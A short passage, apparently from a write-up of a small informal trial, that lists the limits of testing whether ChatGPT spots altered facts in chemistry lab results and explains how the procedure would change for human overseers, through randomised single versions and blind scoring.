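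The trial is too small to show how well ChatGPT checks chemistry. Lavinda ran each version once, scored the answers alone while knowing which version was which, and could not identify the model behind the website. All six versions came from one experiment, and only one was correct, which is too few to estimate a false alarm rate. The stages always came in the same order, so the second may have helped because of the teaching assistant, the request to look again or the extra turn. Some versions broke the rule of changing only one fact. For example, the one with a lower melting point also described the product as "pure".

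The procedure needs some changes when the overseers are people. An overseer who saw both versions of a spreadsheet could compare them and find the altered cell without understanding it, so each person should see only one, chosen at random. Different people should see the neutral request and the line-by-line request, because people can't forget being told to look for mistakes. The experimenter also needs many such pairs, and someone who doesn't know which version an overseer saw should score the answers.
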